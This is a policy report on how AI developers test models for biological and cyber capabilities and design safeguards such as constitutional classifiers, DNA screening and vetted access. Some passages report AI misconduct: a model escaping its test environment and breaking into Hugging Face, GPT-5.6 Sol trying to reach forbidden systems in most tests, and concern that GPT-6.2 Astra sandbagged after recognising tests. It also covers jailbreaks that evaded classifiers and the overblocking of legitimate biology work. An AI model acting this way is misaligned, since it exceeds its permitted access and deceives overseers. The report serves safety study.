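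The companies' own ratings still differ. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, "Critical" for cyber. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the company's earlier models on every cyber test it published, but that it saw no sign of the model developing new kinds of attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 presents this as a judgement about the model. Because the two companies use different thresholds, their ratings do not show which model is more dangerous.

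Biology is harder to simulate. The GPT-6.2 tests include an exercise by the firm Sequitur Research in which Astra ran a simulated laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It designed the experiment, operated the instruments, handled samples and dealt with mistakes, with no guidance once a run had started. Unlike exam questions, this tests persistence and planning. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and it can only include mishaps that its designers thought of. OpenAI also has not decided what result would be worrying.

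Another new test, EUREKA-Bench, asks the model to invent prediction methods in computational biology, such as for protein stability. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. It reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. The link to an actual weapon is indirect, so it would be hard to base a threshold on a high score.

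### Probing by experts

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests for the "High" level from those for the "Critical" level. The higher levels tend to concern new weapons, for which no answer key can exist, so developers depend on experts to judge what the model produces. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading specialists in pandemic science to use a version without safeguards. The specialists asked short, open-ended questions, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. They concluded that the model handled such questions poorly because it struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. Their verdict is informative, but it is hard to check because OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons, and two other specialists might have asked better questions.

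Anthropic faced the same difficulty with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos and Fable are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's upper biology threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a research scenario with the model and then submitted a report. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths.

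Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model cited papers of only shallow relevance and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The evidence on speed rests on guesses about how people would have managed without the model, since there was no comparison group. Anthropic was right to give more weight to the weaknesses, because they concern judgement, which is what a rare expert would supply.

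Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is probably below the threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear which higher number would have put it over. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the faults that hold these models back, and doubts that this method would catch such a sudden improvement in advance. The doubt is well founded if the improvement comes from users discovering a better way of working with a model already on sale, because the exercise would be over and its result out of date. An exercise held before release could still reveal that a new model was suddenly much better.

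Real experiments test a model's ideas more strictly than graders do, because a plausible but wrong idea fails. OpenAI and the biosecurity startup Red Queen Bio built such a test in 2025. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested improvements to laboratory procedures, scientists carried them out, and the model used their results to suggest more. But the scientists supplied all the manual skill, so the test provides little evidence about what a beginner could do.

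### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure how much a model helps beginners by giving it to some and withholding it from others. The largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

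Participants then worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The five tasks together represented making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them. The main measure of success was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

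| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

The models made no significant difference on the main measure, but the interval is wide. The models could have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would succeed. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

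The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI models as without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the AI models helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also tracked 22 intermediate steps and found that more people reached the step with AI models than without them in 21 cases. The AI models most likely helped modestly, mainly with getting started and making progress.

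A developer could not have used this result to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. If "significant" uplift meant raising an attacker's chance of success by half, both the main estimate and the pooled estimate would be consistent with a model above or below the threshold. A study would need more than a thousand people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size, from 6.6% to 9.9%.

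The same models did very well on virology questions, and the trial suggests why this helped beginners so little. Experts wrote those questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Four in ten participants with access to models never gave them a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

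The trial is a baseline for later models. Newer models can correct some of the obstacles it found, such as wrong sequences, and users are also becoming more skilled. Other obstacles, such as clumsy hands, will take longer to overcome. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. But they also supplied the laboratory and materials and set each step as a separate task, so even the few participants who succeeded had not shown that they could do the whole job alone. The developers' Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders and had a seat on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

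### Signs of real misuse

Real incidents have begun to provide evidence about what AI models can do in cybersecurity. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that urges the United States to invest in AI for cyber offence and defence, lists three. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely. In July 2026, a model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country.

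An incident can prove that an ability exists outside a test, which no simulation can do. It doesn't show how much the model added, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without it, and failed attempts mostly go unrecorded. In the Hugging Face case, the model was taking a cyber test and no attacker had directed it, so the case was not misuse. A lack of incidents is even weaker evidence, because attackers hide their activity. In biology, a developer that waited for an incident to prove the ability would get that proof only after an attack.

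### How tests mislead

When the strongest models all score near the maximum on a test, it can no longer measure how far their abilities exceed it. ExploitBench reached this point with Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". Once scores reach the maximum, a developer needs a harder test before it can say anything about the next threshold.

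Weak prompting, by contrast, shows up as a low score that jumps when testers change the instructions or add tools without changing the model. To avoid this, OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort, which gives an upper bound. It runs its ordinary safety tests at the lowest setting because that is how most users see the model. Booz Allen argues that testing a model without the software and tools around it understates the risk. This applies most strongly to cybersecurity, where attackers can build such tools themselves.

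Refusals also lower scores. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 48 of the remaining 80 correctly. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, it scores 48%. If they leave the refusals out, as SecureBio does, it scores 60%. The second figure is a better measure of ability, but testers who use it must assume that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be the dangerous ones that matter most. Testing a version of the model without refusal training avoids the problem, but only the developer can supply one.

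A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Astra's scores on the "High" biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz (2026) worries in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model may have underperformed on purpose. A small fall could equally be due to chance. Comparing the scores with the model's performance on similar tasks that do not look like tests would help distinguish the two explanations.

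Trials with people are also slow. During the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. SecureBio first received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public release, less than half the time that the laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial took. So the most informative evidence is nearly always about an older model, and a developer has to extrapolate to the new one.

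Most of these errors make a model look less capable than it is. The main exceptions are test answers that leaked into the training data and exam scores that do not carry over to laboratory work. If a model scores just below a threshold, its developer therefore has some reason to suspect that its true capability is higher, especially in cybersecurity, where the tests are close to the real activity.

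### When the evidence is unclear

When OpenAI is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the threshold as crossed. It applied this rule to cyber in December 2025, when it began to plan as though each new model could reach "High". It followed the same rule when it announced tighter controls on Astra on August 7, 2026. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold, so following the rule had brought the controls forward by 25 days.

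Such caution is justified when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost $30 million a year in running expenses and blocked legitimate work, and that they would prevent $300 million of expected harm a year if the model has crossed the threshold and none if it has not. They are worth having if the probability that the model has crossed exceeds 30 ÷ 300, or 10%. If they cost $150 million, the required probability rises to 50%. A developer therefore doesn't need to be convinced that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, but the more legitimate work they block, the more convinced it should be. Anthropic admits that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses because it chose a wide safety margin.

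Anthropic applied a different default to its upper biology threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2. Despite that uncertainty, Anthropic did not treat the threshold as crossed, although it had done so with the lower threshold in 2025. Its defence is that it found specific weaknesses it considered disqualifying, which is better evidence than a mere absence of proof. The choice also made less practical difference than it seems to, because Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had already given Fable 5. A commentary on gentic.news argues that having only a final threshold creates a structural bias, because doubtful evidence then tends to lead to the answer "not crossed". It recommends intermediate warning levels, so that a developer has to justify doing nothing at an earlier stage.

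Warning levels would help, as long as they come with numbers. A developer that treats every model as having crossed the threshold, as a precaution, has little reason to find out which ones have. Regulators and customers then learn nothing about a model from the label "Treated as High". A developer that classifies a model as a precaution should therefore state what result would change its mind, and in which direction. Anthropic, for example, could have said in advance what feasibility score, from how many teams, would have counted as Mythos 5.2 crossing CB-2.

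## Choosing safeguards for biology

Once a developer treats a model as having crossed its lower biology threshold, the developer has to decide what to block, for whom, and how much to leave to others. Three claims about biology usually guide the decision: few users need the most dangerous knowledge, the worst harm cannot be undone, and someone must still do physical work to turn advice into harm. Each is partly true, and the exceptions affect which safeguards make sense.

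### Do few users need the dangerous knowledge?

Safeguards block very few users overall, but the burden falls mainly on people in a few fields. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a new generation of Anthropic's classifiers for CBRN weapons on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the classifiers flagged 0.05% of them. If 1% of requests concerned biology (an invented figure) and every block fell on those, the classifiers would block one biology request in twenty.

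In much of virology, toxicology and molecular design, the same specialist question can come from a drug company or an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. This area is much larger than the narrow set of weaponization requests that OpenAI blocks for everyone.

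In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. One was studying how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals. This wording does not show that any of them intended to build a weapon. NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* treats the cases as encouraging, since Anthropic detected and stopped the activity. They are also a reason not to rely on content alone, because a classifier that reads only the words cannot distinguish two people who ask the same question. Against trained scientists, a developer depends more on knowing who the user is and watching the account over time. Content classifiers stop novices more easily, because novices need much more help.

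### Can the harm be undone?

Even after someone releases a contagious pathogen, the size of the outbreak depends on how quickly others detect it and respond. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes building up detection, attribution and response partly to discourage attackers, who would have less to gain. RAND made a similar argument in August 2026. This could deter a state that wants a predictable military advantage, but it would do less to deter someone who would count a smaller outbreak as a success.

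Better public health therefore lowers the residual risk, but there is still reason for strict prevention. That reason is strongest for contagious agents, so a developer that is equally strict about all of toxicology needs a different justification, such as the difficulty of defining a boundary that a classifier can apply.

### Does a physical step remain?

An attacker needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and Raj Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers". Hong and colleagues' trial supports this for novices, since only about 5% of those with AI models completed the central tasks, even in an already equipped laboratory.

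The barrier is much lower for a scientist who already has a laboratory, and lower still for a government. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These attackers may mainly lack the help with design and troubleshooting that the model can provide.

Automation could also lower the barrier for everyone else. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, warned that automated laboratories might make it easier for non-specialists to produce biological agents, depending on the safety mechanisms that the laboratories adopt. Panjabi proposes watching for three developments:

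- someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement;
- an AI-generated sequence of concern reaches a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory;
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

He pairs the first with independent testing before release, the second with watermarks and tracing for design tools, and the third with wider screening of DNA orders. But the second sign depends on a supplier noticing a worrying order, so it could be missed where suppliers don't yet screen orders.

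### How constitutional classifiers work

A novice would need reliable help over a long period, so developers can reduce the risk a lot by interrupting it. Anthropic's main tool for this is the constitutional classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company built the first version.

Building the classifier begins with a "constitution", which lists in plain language the content to allow and the content to restrict. The version for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. Listing the allowed content keeps the classifier from blocking everything on the subject.

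A language model without refusal training then uses the rules to write example requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. The researchers expand this set by translating and rewording the examples and adding known jailbreak styles, and they mix in ordinary harmless conversations from contractors. If the threat changes, they can edit the rules and generate a new set, without waiting to collect real dangerous conversations.

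They train two classifiers on the examples. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate passes a set limit.

Most of the protection comes from these classifiers. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts that people had written to attack the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training reduced this rate only to 14%. Adding the request classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

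### What the first version achieved

The classifiers are designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner cannot tell which answers are wrong. In a simplified model, they give an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. The chance of getting detailed answers at all steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This allows one try at each step and treats the steps as independent, so an attacker who kept trying would do better.

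Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it useless as a product.

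In automated tests, the improved version blocked about 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It was also practical, refusing an additional 0.38% of real traffic and adding 23.7% to computing costs. The thousands of hours of human attacks were against the earlier version, which did not have this low refusal rate. The 0.38% figure is for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to rules for all CBRN weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone found one universal jailbreak during a bounty programme for the first generation.

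### The second version

The first version had a structural weakness because each classifier checked only half of the conversation, and testers found attacks that looked harmless in each half. Such attacks often make the model less competent, which limits what an attacker gains. On graduate-level science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, but another reduced it only to 49%, and future attacks may reduce it even less.

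Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This was more robust but took 50% more computing power to run. To reduce that, they first screened traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The final system ran the probe on all traffic, passed about 5.5% of it to a full classifier, and used a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to block.

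The table shows the four systems compared. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Serious flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost of the classifiers (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, separate classifiers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
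| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is large. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The other improvements are smaller or less certain than they appear. Anthropic advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but it measured the two rates under different rules and on different samples of traffic. In the direct comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

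Testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts on the first version and one in 198,000 attempts on the last. If the two versions were equally robust, testers would still find one flaw or none in the last version about one time in seven by chance. No tester found a universal jailbreak in the last version during an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The classifiers make attacks take more time and effort, which gives account monitoring more time to work.

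### Moving the line

For Claude Fable 5, which could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, Anthropic started with a much broader classifier that blocked almost every biology question. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 5. This mild response makes sense because attackers are rare. Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million requests produce 500 blocks. If only one of those came from an attacker, banning all 500 users would be unreasonable, but giving them a slightly weaker answer is tolerable.

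On August 7, 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier with one trained on more detailed rules. In the company's tests, biology requests triggered the switch to Opus 5 about 85% less often. Fable 5 now answers more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework, and gives clinicians more help. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that virology and toxicology remain barred. Anthropic said that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use content, but its announcement included no figure for missed attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

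A developer's false-positive rate may exclude legitimate requests that it meant to block. As of September 2026, Anthropic lists biology among its classifiers with the lowest false-positive rates. But the company intends to block dual-use work, so by its definition, blocking a virologist's ordinary research question doesn't count as a false positive. It also charges for biology requests that it blocks before answering, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A regulator that wants to know how much safeguards hinder science should ask for the share of legitimate requests blocked, whether or not the developer meant to block them.

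### Biological design tools

Most of these safeguards are designed for models that converse. Biological design tools predict or generate proteins, genetic sequences and other molecules, and their main users are already specialists. Participants in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) said that general models give more people the ability to cause harm, while design tools may raise the limit of what sophisticated attackers can do. A single approach to governance is unlikely to suit both.

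Drug and biotechnology companies keep many of their tools and data private, so access to them is already restricted. Open tools, many of them from universities and research institutes, are the greater concern, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

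Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sounds more optimistic. It describes access control as widely used for such tools and data filtering as increasingly common. But the Forum classified types of safeguard and did not count the tools that have them, so the survey is better evidence of how well protected the field is. The Forum also reports that request monitoring and refusal training both exist only in theory for these tools. One reason is that dangerous outputs are hard to define. People can read a chatbot's instructions, but they may not know what a new protein does until someone makes it.

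The remaining options are to control who uses a tool and what it learns from. Under managed access, a developer keeps the tool on its own computers and lets approved scientists use it there. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, suggests tiered access to data, with most biological data staying open and only legitimate scientists getting the datasets most relevant to misuse. Restricting data has an important advantage over restricting tools because it affects every tool anyone trains later, including those released openly. But it cannot withdraw data people have already copied, and it may slow the research the data was collected for. Data restrictions therefore make the most sense for small, new datasets with an obvious connection to misuse.

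Someone also has to decide which tools need controls. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues describe a Global Risk Index that rates tools by misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability, but does not disclose which tools it assessed. Withholding the names avoids advertising the most dangerous tools, but also prevents a university from checking whether its own tool is among them.

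General models are now blurring the distinction between the two kinds of system. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that Claude had used open-source design tools to design proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, with a computing budget of up to $10,000 per target. The report presents this as reducing the time and computing expertise that such work requires. A month later, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) described how Claude had made more than 30 open-source models run about four times as fast on average. Anthropic released the improved code.

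A general model that can run specialist design tools is useful for drug discovery, but it also lets people use tools they could not operate before. Its safeguards therefore matter for design tools too. Anthropic keeps protein design out of general access on its most capable model. This prevents unvetted users from having that model run the tools, but it does not stop users who can run them unaided.

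### Screening DNA orders

Turning a digital biological design into a physical one requires DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist suppliers. A supplier can screen the order by comparing its sequence with those of known dangerous agents, and the customer by checking their identity and whether they have a legitimate use. These checks complement each other because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that should never go to an unknown private address.

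The weakness of screening is that not every supplier does it. If nine suppliers screen and a tenth does not, an attacker can buy from the tenth, and the nine bear a cost that their competitor avoids. Voluntary screening therefore penalises careful companies, which is a strong argument for a legal duty to screen.

In the United States, no such duty covers the whole market. A 2024 White House framework was meant to make federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. Even in full force, such a rule would not cover private buyers. Harvard's Belfer Center still describes American screening as not binding on the full private market. According to Panjabi, a bipartisan Senate bill on screening made no progress between January and October 2026.

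Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen, but it won't be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. A developer that cites screening to justify looser safeguards should therefore specify which suppliers and countries it means.

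Screening at the supplier also misses people who make DNA in their own laboratories with benchtop synthesizers. Panjabi wants screening on these machines and at cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments that customers order online. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, on which he serves, recommends the watermarks and tracing that he proposes for design tools. A watermark could help a supplier or investigator link a suspicious sequence to the tool that produced it, if the tool's developer had built one in and nobody had removed it.

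### The case for paying more attention to accidents

Classifiers, vetting and DNA screening mainly target people who intend harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, which Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman published in August 2026, argues that policymakers should give more attention to biosafety, the management of accidents and errors. Laboratory accidents have long caused harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, and some of them will work in what GovAI calls a gray zone of under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who mean no harm but handle dangerous material without adequate safety systems.

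An example with invented numbers shows why the gray zone matters. If AI doubles the number of laboratories doing a certain kind of work, accidents double if the new laboratories are as careful as the existing ones, and quadruple if each new laboratory has three times as many accidents as an existing one.

GovAI has four priorities:

- make biosafety certification a condition of managed access to high-risk models and tools;
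- create a central register of AI-related biological incidents and near misses;
- have insurers, funders and investors take biosafety standards into account;
- set containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

Certification is well aimed, because the scientists who pass a developer's vetting are the ones who will use its models for hazardous work, and checking their identity and purpose does little to establish whether their laboratories are safe. But people in the gray zone are the least likely to apply for vetted access, so certification will mostly reach laboratories that already have safety staff. Funding conditions are similarly limited. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* found that American oversight of research applies mainly to federally funded work, which leaves gaps elsewhere. Insurers and investors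 could reach some private companies, but hardly any hobbyists.

GovAI acknowledges that most accidents have small consequences. Deliberate attacks are rarer but potentially far worse, so spending more on biosafety would be a mistake if the money came from preventing attacks. But biosafety measures often help prevent attacks too. Tracking dangerous material and controlling access to laboratories make both theft and accidents less likely, and reporting near misses can expose unauthorized work. There is therefore a case for these shared measures even if preventing attacks is the only goal.

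### Researchers who cannot use the best models

Biologists have reason to complain about the present safeguards. Anthropic admits that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI concedes in describing its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The companies cite these users' work as the greatest benefit of AI. Although nobody will trace the deaths to a classifier, people also die when a medicine is delayed.

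Anthropic defends the broad blocks on the grounds that they let it release Fable 5 to everyone else weeks or months sooner. That justifies blocking as a temporary measure, but the justification weakens the longer the blocks last. The companies' long-term solution is trusted access. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a programme for life scientists, set up with the US government. Vetted researchers can now apply to use the company's strongest model through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI limits its programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

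This resolves the complaint for a large university or drug company with staff to handle the application. A small laboratory, a new company or a scientist in a country the developer knows little about may wait longer or never qualify, even when the research is just as valuable. Developers could reduce this unfairness by publishing their criteria and deadlines and letting applicants appeal.

Vetting also cannot establish what a scientist will do later. The five misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed involved researchers, and an approved institution may employ someone who intends harm. Developers therefore have good reason to keep monitoring vetted accounts and refusing the small set of weaponization requests that even a vaccine laboratory has no need to make.

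## Choosing safeguards for cybersecurity

A developer can't just copy its biology safeguards for cybersecurity, because the four questions about attackers, legitimate use, repair and outside defences have different answers there. For example, hardly any biologists need to make a pathogen more dangerous, but nearly every large organisation needs someone to attack its own computers to find the weak points before a criminal does.

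*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) finds two common types of threshold among the Forum's member developers. One covers models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other covers models that can run a whole attack without a human. The frameworks generally have no threshold for help to highly skilled, well-funded attackers, including states, although such attackers are already active and could do the most harm. The Forum also leaves open how to count small gains spread across many attackers. A model that made thousands of novices slightly better at attacking could overwhelm defenders.

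OpenAI also plans for attacks that no user asked for, which checking users' identities does not prevent. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company built tests to elicit similar behavior from its models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its normal safeguards off, tried to access the forbidden systems in 56% of these tests, and that Astra never did.

The prospects for repair and outside help are better. The people who maintain a program can fix a flaw, network providers can filter out likely attacks in the meantime, and monitoring firms can spot intruders. But each affected computer remains vulnerable until its owner installs the fix. A developer therefore has good reason to give defenders early access to the AI capabilities it withholds from attackers.

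### Why blocking a topic works badly

OpenAI's example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) is the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". It could come from a programmer who plans to repair the code or from a thief who has copied it. They differ in whether the code's owner has given permission, which a classifier cannot tell from the request. In biology, a classifier can at least look for content that almost nobody needs.

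Anthropic ran 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 at different levels of access. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for users without special access. They blocked 46 tasks for users approved for defensive work and none for teams approved to carry out authorised attacks. With those teams' level of access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

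Only the user's status changed between these runs. Content blocks can evidently keep an unvetted user away from this sort of work, but they no longer restrain a team on these tasks once Anthropic has approved it for attack work. Preventing misuse then depends on whether Anthropic was right to approve the team and whether anyone notices what the team does next.

Unapproved users can also try jailbreaks. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the rest, about one in twelve. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitoring now covers more of high-risk users' activity.

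### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started the programme in February 2026, the month it released the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals in security work. Teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only scheme.

In April, the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less and to analyse software without its source code. OpenAI explains in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it does not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it prefers objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it can increasingly automate. Such criteria are fairer than one employee's judgement, though identity checks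 reveal little about a user's intentions.

Another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company intended it to refuse fewer requests from approved customers, not to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Much of the same ability was therefore already in the public model, behind refusals and classifiers, so vetting customers could never replace those safeguards.

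In August, OpenAI added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reported. The whole programme is now called Daybreak. The table lists the levels as OpenAI described them in November 2026. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
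|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing extra, though code review, patching and planning against threats are all allowed | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several earlier models, for work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking fixes | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, and individuals only by exception | GPT-5.6 Cyber, for penetration testing and for proving that a flaw is exploitable | Fewer refusals |
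| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Organisations that OpenAI has approved for this model | GPT-6 Cyber as well | Fewer refusals |

Individual applicants for Blue must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device needed for access. The account then stops accepting passwords and text-message codes. Organisations describe their security work and what they want to use the models for. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

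Even after an organisation is approved, the reduced refusals stay off until someone switches them on. The organisation chooses which employees and projects may use them. It may not resell the access or build it into a product for its own customers. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from network addresses on an approved list.

At every level, OpenAI bans work on any system that the user neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. In May it said its safeguards still blocked approved defenders from activities including stealing login details, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. The ban is harder to enforce technically at the top level, because a model built for penetration testing has to attack real systems and cannot check whether the owner agreed. Enforcement there depends more on the contract and on monitoring.

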